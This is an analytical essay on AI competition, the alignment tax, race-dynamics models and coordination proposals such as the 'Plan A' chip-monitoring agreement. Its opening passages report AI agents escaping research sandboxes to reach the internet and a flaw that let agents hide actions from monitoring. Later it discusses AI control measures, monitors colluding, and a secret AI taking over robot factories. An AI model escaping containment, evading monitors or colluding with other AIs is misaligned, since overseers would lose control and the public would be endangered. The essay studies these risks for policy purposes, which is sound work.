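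OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on October 1.

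The repairs may have been incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

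Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company wrote on August 31 that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside parties and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, but they are weak evidence that it would carry out Plan C. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days, compared with six months in the optimistic example above. The company spent much of that time on containment, which makes a misaligned model less dangerous without making it aligned. Visible incidents also prompted both pauses, whereas Plan C requires a company to stop when its AI reaches a certain capability, even if everything seems to be going well.

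### Whether it pays to race for a lead

A company that already has a lead can use it to pause and work on alignment with little harm to anyone else. A company that races to get a lead also brings the dangerous stage closer, which leaves researchers less time before the pause. The months it gains are worth more than the months it loses if AI is doing much of the research by then, but the gained months are harder to use for work that AI can't speed up.

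Two companies face the same five years of work as before. The one that races reaches the dangerous stage with a nine-month lead. The steady one arrives a year later with a five-month lead.

- If researchers can start all the work early and AI can speed all of it up, both succeed. The steady company does one year's worth in its extra year, and AI does the other four in 4.8 months. The racer needs six months and has nine.
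- If AI can't speed up a fifth of the work, but researchers can start that part early, only the steady company succeeds. It finishes the slow part in the extra year and again needs 4.8 months for the rest. The racer needs 16.8 months.
- If none of the work can begin until the dangerous system is nearly there, and AI can speed all of it up, only the racer succeeds. Both companies need six months, and the steady one has five.

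Greenblatt and Larsen's case for a late pause relies on conditions like those in the last example. They are right that some failures will appear only in very capable systems. But people can start some of the slow work now, such as deciding what evidence would justify trusting an AI, and a race leaves less time for it.

The example also assumes that racing lengthens the lead by four months, which is doubtful because rivals speed up in response and learn from whatever the leader releases or fails to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on public tests in September 2026, after years of competition.

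The racer also might not stop. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* assumes a developer whose sole objective is to reduce the risk of a takeover. Real companies have investors and customers, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect chief executives to push hard to stay ahead. They discuss a company that pauses permanently, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them its safety research, but they consider this politically very unlikely.

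A country's lead also affects negotiations. Marsh points out that a longer American lead could let the United States spend more on safety without falling behind. It could also make China more willing to negotiate, since China would have more to lose from a race. But it would make racing more attractive to the United States, which might then refuse a deal that China wanted. He can't tell which effect is larger. He prefers to prepare for an agreement now, because verification gets harder as China makes more of its own chips and the total number of chips grows.

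## Why competition may require coordination before alignment

Competition may keep companies from using a reliable alignment method even after researchers find one. Suppose researchers publish such a method, and using it makes each new model take 20 percent longer to train. A company that uses the method falls behind one that doesn't. If its leaders fear losing customers, or losing a race that they think will decide the future, they have a reason to skip the method or use only part of it. Their rivals have the same reason. Each company might willingly accept the delay if the others did too, but none can make the others accept it. The method could then go unused until a law or an agreement required every developer to use it.

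If this argument is right, coordination has to come first even if alignment methods are easy to discover, as long as using them puts a developer at a disadvantage and rivals are close. Much therefore depends on how large that disadvantage is.

### What alignment costs

The extra expense of making AI aligned is called the alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Alignment tax* summarizes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between paying this tax and reducing it. People can get the tax paid by, for example, persuading one developer or coordinating several, and alignment research can reduce it by making AI easier to align.

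Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, described three forms of the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, with figures from OpenAI's early models:

- Lost performance. Leike suggests measuring this by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to do as well as an unaligned one. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better result, the tax is 100 percent.
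- Development cost, which includes researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who judge the model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3.
- Delay between finishing the raw model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three, though he expected more capable models to need new techniques.

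AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same division and points out that a method can be competitive in one respect but not in another. It predicts that training advanced systems to have human values would sacrifice little performance but take a long time to get right. Such a method suits a world that changes slowly, but in a close race, a company with a three-week lead would lose it to a three-month delay, even if the method had no other drawbacks.

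All of these are part of the tax on aligning one system. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo compares that tax to the price of seat belts and airbags, without which nobody can build a safe car. Pausing a whole program is a different burden, because the company stops raising capability while its researchers work out what to do next, as if a carmaker closed its factory until someone invented the seat belt.

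Suppose a company trains five generations of models on the way to superintelligence. Alignment adds a month to each, and the company also halts twice, for four months each time, to find out why a design failed. A rival that copies the finished method avoids the eight months of halts and adds only the five months of alignment work. Competition can therefore discourage a company both from using a known method and from spending the time to discover one, since its rivals can copy the discovery.

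### A race in which every team knows how to be safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score.

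The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI is a disaster for every team. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In this model, every team can choose complete safety from the start, so people have already solved alignment. The remaining uncertainty is how much of the solution the winner will use.

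Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of a safe success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team is content to lose as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

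The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can have without losing, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least e.

With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.5 when e = 0.2. When e = 0.5, it is only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The leader would like to be safer, but if it raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The second team would value that win at almost 0.4 and a win by the leader at only 0.25.

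Armstrong and colleagues then draw the teams' capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A larger µ means that skill matters more relative to skipping precautions. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, their formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster when the teams know each other's capabilities. Reducing e to 0.5 lowers this to 42 percent. Increasing the number of teams to five while keeping e at 0.5 raises it back to 67 percent.

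In the model, information also increases the danger. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A leader gives up nearly all its precautions when it knows its rival is right behind it, and a team without that information can't react this way.

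Both findings have exceptions. Complete ignorance is always safest, but when µ and enmity are low, sharing all information can be safer than having each team know only its own capability. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk if µ is high enough, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The finding on information poses a problem for the coordination route, because an agreement requires each side to see what the others are doing. But the model doesn't include agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and suggest that teams could agree to be safer than competition alone would allow.

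The results also depend on three assumptions: there is a single prize, precautions always slow a team down, and a disaster is no worse for the team that causes it than for anyone else. These assumptions have not described the industry well so far. If two teams are exactly tied, the formula gives zero safety for any enmity above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied in September 2026, yet both took precautions. A company that sells products needs some safety to have customers, and coming second in one round does not put it out of business. The model may fit better near the end of the race, if the leaders come to believe the winner will take everything.

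The model can also show what happens if alignment requires giving up less capability. In the original version, complete safety always reduces capability by one unit. If it reduces capability by t units instead, the leader's safety level becomes Δ/(te). With a gap Δ of 0.1 and e = 0.5, lowering t from 1 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 1. Research that reduces the capability loss can therefore replace an agreement in this model, although in some other models reducing the loss raises the risk because developers race harder.

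### Whether winning is worth it for a state

In the model, a team that wins safely benefits from having raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that this would be true of a country. They examine the argument that the United States should build superintelligence before China does. The argument rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should not want a race.

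A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centers before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't realize what superintelligence could do, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but that would be very difficult with a project so large. China might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. China could also erase the US lead by stealing the research, and preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

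If the project survives, its owner still has to control the AI it produces, because an AI that can defeat every other military can also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage is plausible only if capability rises too fast for rivals to keep up, which would also leave very little time to develop controls.

Controlling the system brings a further danger, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The United States could therefore lose its own democracy by winning a race meant to protect democracy.

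Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example of a trust dilemma, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these numbers, a country should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If p is that chance, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the two are equal at p = 1/9. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

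The threshold is low only because being left behind (0) is valued just slightly below racing together (1). If being left behind is worth −20 instead, a country does better by holding back only when it is more than 72 percent confident that its rival is holding back too. A government that cares most about survival might well use a value that low. Katzke and Futerman's best answer is that a race could also end in war or loss of control, so racing together may be almost as bad as being left behind.

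They also give an example in which a well-informed country still builds superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that brought the Chinese chance below 10 percent would reverse the decision. But if alignment research had already reduced the American risk to 2 percent, the agreement would have to bring the Chinese chance below 2 percent. An agreement is therefore easier to reach while both sides doubt that they can control what they are building, which is a reason to negotiate early.

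*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Neither argument applies easily to companies. A company that pulls ahead does not risk a military attack from its rivals, and it keeps the profits if it wins. Companies may therefore be in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma even if their governments are not. In that case, a government that wanted to hold back would also have to restrain its own companies.

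### Whether aligned systems can pay for themselves

The argument from competition fails if alignment puts developers at little disadvantage or makes their products better. Leike found signs that alignment made OpenAI's early models more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The original was hard to use because it hadn't been trained to help users.

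*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a large alignment tax looks increasingly unlikely. In its survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65 percent disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks companies invest far too little in alignment even for their own selfish interests, and that doing more would increase their sales. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports his view.

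Measurements of recent reasoning models are less favorable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

Better training can avoid part of this loss. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes some of it to training models to imitate complete answers unlike their own, which disrupts their reasoning in general. It proposes starting from the model's own answers and correcting mainly the passages that matter for safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds specially written text to a model's earliest training data and reports only a marginal effect on capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of the evidence,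 recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

These results suggest that the tax from current safety training is modest and that developers can lower it. But much of this training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence about the tax of making sure that a much more capable system isn't hiding its goals. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files because they notice when it does, but they can't pay extra for one without hidden goals if nobody can tell which models have them.

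*Here are some different things you might have clustered as “alignment tax”*, a reply to the negative-tax argument, adds that “alignment tax” can mean more than the average effect of alignment work on usefulness. It can also mean how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work could make every product on sale more useful while the dangerous system remained easier to build.

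Even a high tax may be affordable for an AI that does alignment research because, as Leike points out, it isn't competing in a market. If the research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget without the tax, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to only 11 percent. This helps the case for alignment first, but delay is still a problem. If alignment falls behind capability, Leike writes, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he calls a very difficult coordination problem.

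The law can also make a company pay for accidents it causes. Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost the company $20 billion in damages. The expected damages are $200 million, so the company should buy a $100 million safeguard that would prevent the accident, whatever its rivals do.

Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion has a 0.01 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million. Liability therefore gives it no reason to spend more than $50 million on preventing the disaster. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the company would pay no damages at all.

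Liability also applies to every company in a country, so where it works, it is an existing form of coordination. Governments have also imposed delays more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. But American rules don't bind Chinese competitors.

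### What people inside the companies report

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published a short petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI research might soon become automated and that capability could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It added that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

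The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this restraint is why so many people could sign. Someone could support the request while believing a slowdown was premature or might never be necessary.

The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. These percentages are rough because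 the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

Some signers described how competition affected their own work. *Pacing the Frontier*, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains the 70 comments posted by that evening. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to constrain all the laboratories "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous, but he had seen it press laboratories to cut corners on safety. His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety briefly gets well-intentioned attention before everyone returns to the race.

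These three comments are direct testimony that competition reduces safety work, from people whose employers might prefer them not to give it. But the signers chose to take part, and here they describe the pressure in general terms. None of the three gives an example of a finished alignment method that a company declined to use.

Coordination may also be needed because alignment research is unfinished. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If he is right, laboratories need to coordinate first to gain time for research, and later to ensure that everyone uses the results.

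The companies' endorsements are weaker evidence. A company might support the letter because it would slow down if its rivals did, or only because it wants to look responsible, since the request doesn't yet require it to do anything. Companies also have a practical reason to turn to the government. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both mention antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from agreeing among themselves to limit what they produce.

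Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the letter's admission that society might need to buy time, but he thought the letter understated the danger. The letter suggests using that time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, among other things. Soares considers human security measures futile once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, and he thinks society should avoid that stage altogether.

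The signers disagree about when to use the tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, thinks deliberate pacing may never be necessary and would first require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus.

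## What a coordination-first plan would do

"Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to control the pace of AI development without saying how governments should use them. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published earlier that month, describes in detail one way governments could use them. It is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

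Plan A, the main version of the story, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040, from the 2030 arrival expected if governments did nothing. Larsen says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The agreement therefore has to work between two governments that each expect the other to break it. These ground rules don't settle whether real governments would sign it.

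### Plan A step by step

In the July 2026 version, the plan works as follows:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can check that every chip goes to a licensed customer.
2. The governments find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers the size of small cities, and sales records lead to many of the rest.
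3. They move the chips to licensed data centers. Each side's inspectors visit the other's sites to make sure that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.
4. New training stops temporarily at the start of the deal. In the early 2030s it speeds up again under a common limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train and sell the models.
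5. Companies publish how they train their models. They can look for new algorithms but have to publish those too, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.
6. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI that is about as good as the top human experts in nearly every profession.
7. Millions or billions of these systems work on alignment.
8. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they hand over some powers of government to them, and development toward superintelligence resumes.

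*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules chip owners would face. Factories, buyers and data centers would register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either country stop them at any time.

The monitoring equipment is not ready, but Alexander thinks it could be ready in one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

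The pause in the mid-2030s is the riskiest part of the plan, because the expert-level systems may be only partly aligned. People would rely mainly on control, which means keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out of a data center would take decades, and guards would search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch every action and alert people to anything suspicious. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned systems under tight security to learn what such systems can do.

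Mitchell Porter, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that anyone could hold AI at this level. He expects millions of brilliant AIs to escape human control however closely people regulate them. A reply defending the plan says that all legal AI research would be public, and that a secret project would struggle to use the expert-level systems unnoticed. This addresses cheating by people, but it is a weaker answer to the possibility that the AIs cooperate with one another, because most of the monitors are AIs too.

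If control holds, the first research task is to make the systems trustworthy enough to do honest alignment work. They can then do tens of billions of researcher-years of that work, by Alexander's estimate. The best result would be a new kind of AI simple enough for mathematicians to prove things about.

Alexander writes that this research would take about ten years, but his dates, from the mid-2030s to about 2040, allow only about five. The plan can absorb a delay, because the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The 2040 handover also doesn't require an immediate move to superintelligence. The aligned systems would get the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continued to make policy. Alexander thinks that waiting to build superintelligence would then be much safer, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

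### The four principles

Kokotajlo summarizes the plan in four principles. One is to gain time by prohibiting an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. AI would still get better every year, at roughly the pace of recent decades.

Another is research transparency. Data centers that serve customers would stay private, but those that train models would publish logs of their activity. Safety researchers could then study every leading model, and rivals could see whether a company was taking risks. Citizens could also see which values developers were giving their systems. Otherwise, a company could use a slight bias in a popular chatbot to influence an election.

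Broad diffusion, the third principle, means letting many companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo thinks this would follow from slower progress and published research. Broad diffusion would prevent a few executives or one president from controlling the best systems, and would let the rest of society use AI before AI finishes automating its own development.

The introduction to Kokotajlo's interview puts growth in the resulting economy at about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, with countries limiting themselves to one doubling a year, while Alexander speaks of triple-digit rates. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs, and a public dividend would support everyone. Mowshowitz considers the growth forecasts optimistic but thinks slower growth would barely change the plan's recommendations. The agreement would still be needed if AI became dangerous before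 it became common in ordinary businesses.

The fourth principle, reversibility, addresses a new danger that the other three create. Companies would keep building data centers throughout the deal. Kokotajlo estimates that if the deal collapsed, countries could race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had at the start.

### Destroying data centers if the deal fails

Plan A would restore the original situation by destroying the computing power that countries had added since the deal. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Either country could then destroy the other's machines without attacking its territory, and ideally without killing anyone. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

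Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, compares the accumulated chips to tinder because they would fuel a faster race if the deal failed. How much this should count against the plan depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. A faster race can hardly be worse than an ordinary one that is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, but if the ordinary risk is 10 percent, a failed deal could make it far higher.

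Some invented numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose the deal has an even chance of lasting, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if it lasts and 60 percent if it collapses into a faster race. The total risk under the deal is then 32.5 percent. Someone who thinks racing now carries a 70 percent risk should want the deal, and someone who puts that risk at 10 percent should reject it. But if destroying the new data centers brings back the original race, the second person would put the total risk under the deal at only 7.5 percent. Reversibility can therefore make Plan A attractive even to people who are fairly optimistic about AI.

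Destruction can't fully restore the original situation, because nobody can destroy published knowledge. Davidson points out that a country leaving the deal could immediately use every algorithm the consortium had banned. Many more companies and countries would also have the means to race. A country planning to cheat could move part of its computing power out of reach beforehand. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worries that a secret AI could help with this and then take over the robot factories and drones that the plan's rapid growth had produced.

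### Why the plan does not wait forever

The paper gives three reasons for trying to finish within a decade or two instead of waiting until alignment is certain, even if slowing down is safer.

Agreements break down. Alexander cites New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The reply to Porter gives about a 50 percent chance that Plan A's agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040.

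Some chips would stay hidden. Alexander reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent for a secret project. Kokotajlo says about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. According to the reply to Porter, a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected by 2040.

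Training dangerous AI will also take less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. Training that now takes an enormous data center may one day be possible on a university's computers, and inspectors can't monitor every university.

The last two reasons reinforce each other. Suppose the leading laboratories had just enough computing power for an intelligence explosion when the deal began, and a secret project has a thirtieth as much. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, the project will have enough in about five years. If each halving takes two years, it will need about ten years, and if each takes three, about fifteen. The plan is therefore to slow the improvement of algorithms and let progress come mainly from adding chips, which inspectors can count.

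Evidence on smuggling suggests that tracing chips could be harder than *AI 2040* expects. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The equivalent of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. In one branch of *AI 2040*, a secret project has the equivalent of only about 500,000 H100s.

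The comparison overstates the problem somewhat. Some of the smuggled chips could be in large data centers that inspectors would find, and today's chips will be old by the 2030s. The scenario also assumes the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by early 2029, far more than 660,000. But smuggling breaks the trail of sales records that the governments would follow. The estimate that 98.5 percent of chips are traceable therefore depends on controlling resale before the stock of untraced chips grows.

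### How much risk remains

Kokotajlo gives Plan A about a 15 percent chance of ending in total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone but considers every alternative worse.

The authors' estimates are hard to reconcile. If the deal has a 50 percent chance of failing, and a failed deal leads to the kind of race that Kokotajlo thinks more likely than not to end in disaster, then failed deals alone create a more than 25 percent chance of disaster. The 15 percent estimate therefore looks too low unless many failures would be mild, alignment would have advanced enough by then to make a later race safer, or the estimate covers only cases in which governments keep to the plan.

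The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5 to 20 percent. That estimate is provisional, since Kokotajlo has already changed his own, according to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*. Overall, he expects that people won't solve the problems in time.

### A halt instead of a slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers Barnett and Scher proposed the "off switch", has drafted a stricter agreement. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also start from a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop work that advances general AI capability but let people keep using current applications that are safe. MIRI includes the full treaty text, compares its articles with existing agreements and describes how countries could introduce it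 in stages.

The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that many. Countries would also have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use them, much as in Plan A. Unlike Plan A, which raises its limit on capability throughout the early 2030s, the draft keeps development below the level companies have already reached.

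The draft restricts research as well as training. Better algorithms could let someone build a dangerous system without exceeding the limit on operations, so counting chips would not be enough. The halt could last decades, like the one Barnett and Scher want. MIRI's reasons are that the field is immature and that people understand little about large neural networks.

*AI 2040* also describes a halt, Plan S, in which companies can keep running existing AIs but can't create new ones. Kokotajlo thinks that even then, the next twenty years would bring changes as large as those the internet brought, because businesses have barely begun to use existing systems. *AI 2040* favors Plan A, though not very firmly, mainly on the grounds that any agreement would become unstable over time. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of its authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better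 than Plan A".

Their own estimate for the deal shows why they worry about a long halt. If an agreement has a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years and the risk of collapse stays constant, it has a 12.5 percent chance of lasting thirty years and about a 3 percent chance of lasting fifty. The risk may fall as countries get used to an agreement and build institutions around it. But anyone who wants a halt of several decades needs a reason to expect it to be much more durable than Plan A.

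One commenter's proposal would make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous rather than less likely. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, and would disperse the engineers. He thinks a country that left the agreement would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give diplomats time to revive the deal. He also argues that officials are much better at controlling physical objects than at judging algorithms.

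He illustrates the second point with an imaginary Indian company that makes its AI more capable while claiming only to have improved the user experience. An American agency of 200 people, busy with other complaints, takes months to respond, and by then other companies have copied the method. He doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If the computing power required would otherwise halve every year, halving that pace would still let the secret project in the earlier example catch up in about ten years, which leaves Plan A little room for delay.

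One *AI 2040* author replied that destroying the supply chain could be as good as Plan A or better, but that doing so would make a secret project more valuable. A country with 100,000 hidden chips would have little advantage in a world full of powerful AI, but its advantage might be decisive if nobody else had powerful AI. The commenter answered that spies would probably find such a project, and that its chips would wear out with no factory to replace them. The author didn't think the answer was obvious either way.

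### How fast AI can help with alignment

Supporters of the slowdown and supporters of the halt differ most over how long alignment will take. Kokotajlo thinks a decade may be enough because expert-level AIs would do most of the work. MIRI's estimate of decades allows for much slower research. If MIRI is right, Plan A would bring the world to the edge of superintelligence, with far more computing power than today, and then require governments to hold it there for much longer than its authors expect an agreement to last.

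A halt would still allow some AI help. Chen and colleagues' agents, which fixed well-understood alignment failures, ran on a model that people could keep using under Plan S. The choice is between a few years of help from dangerous expert-level AIs and a longer period of help from weaker systems. Plan A is better if expert-level AIs can do reliable work on questions whose answers people can't score. If they mainly produce convincing mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, making them more capable adds risk without bringing a solution much closer.

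Some supporters of a halt would use the time to make people more intelligent. One commenter suggested that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to wait for generations with enhanced intelligence. An author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least about 40 years, and that smarter people might race faster, noting that many employees of the leading AI companies are already very intelligent.

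### Whether to restrict research as well as chips

Plan A and the stricter halt proposals take almost opposite approaches to sharing research. Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that others can check it. A critic in the same discussion wants the law to punish researchers who spread new methods, because he expects that one of them will eventually find an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. He would let only researchers with security clearances work on advanced AI, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

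An author replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter rules, though, if governments wanted them and could reduce the harm. Another participant noticed that if the two governments shared the secrets and both knew how to build superintelligence with little computing power, either could do so without the other finding out. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but neither country could verify that the other was complying with the agreement.

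Publication has the opposite weakness. It lets each side see what the other is doing, but also gives secret projects free research. The plan partly relies on companies having less reason to invest in discoveries that they must give to their rivals. That may not be enough, because researchers like to publish and many of the discoveries behind current AI came from people who shared their work freely. Dean has accepted that slowing the improvement of algorithms would depend more on regulators than on transparency.

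How much research needs restricting depends largely on whether new methods work without huge amounts of computing power. One participant estimated that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large scale. If so, controlling chips would also control most of the danger from research. The paper adds that radically better methods have rarely appeared far below the computing power of the leading laboratories. But a single exception could defeat an agreement based on chips, and the method might already be public by the time inspectors learned of it.

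## Is coordination too hard to come first?

Someone can accept that competition makes AI more dangerous and still think that starting with coordination is a mistake, because governments won't agree in time. The argument has four premises. Great powers will not give up a chance at a decisive advantage. They can't check well enough whether their rivals are complying. Negotiations take longer than the time left. And work on an agreement takes people and money that would do more good elsewhere.

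The four premises are about where to spend the next dollar, and coordination could still be the bottleneck even if all of them are true. If alignment and defense can't succeed without an agreement, they get no easier when an agreement can't be reached.

### What each side would have to give up

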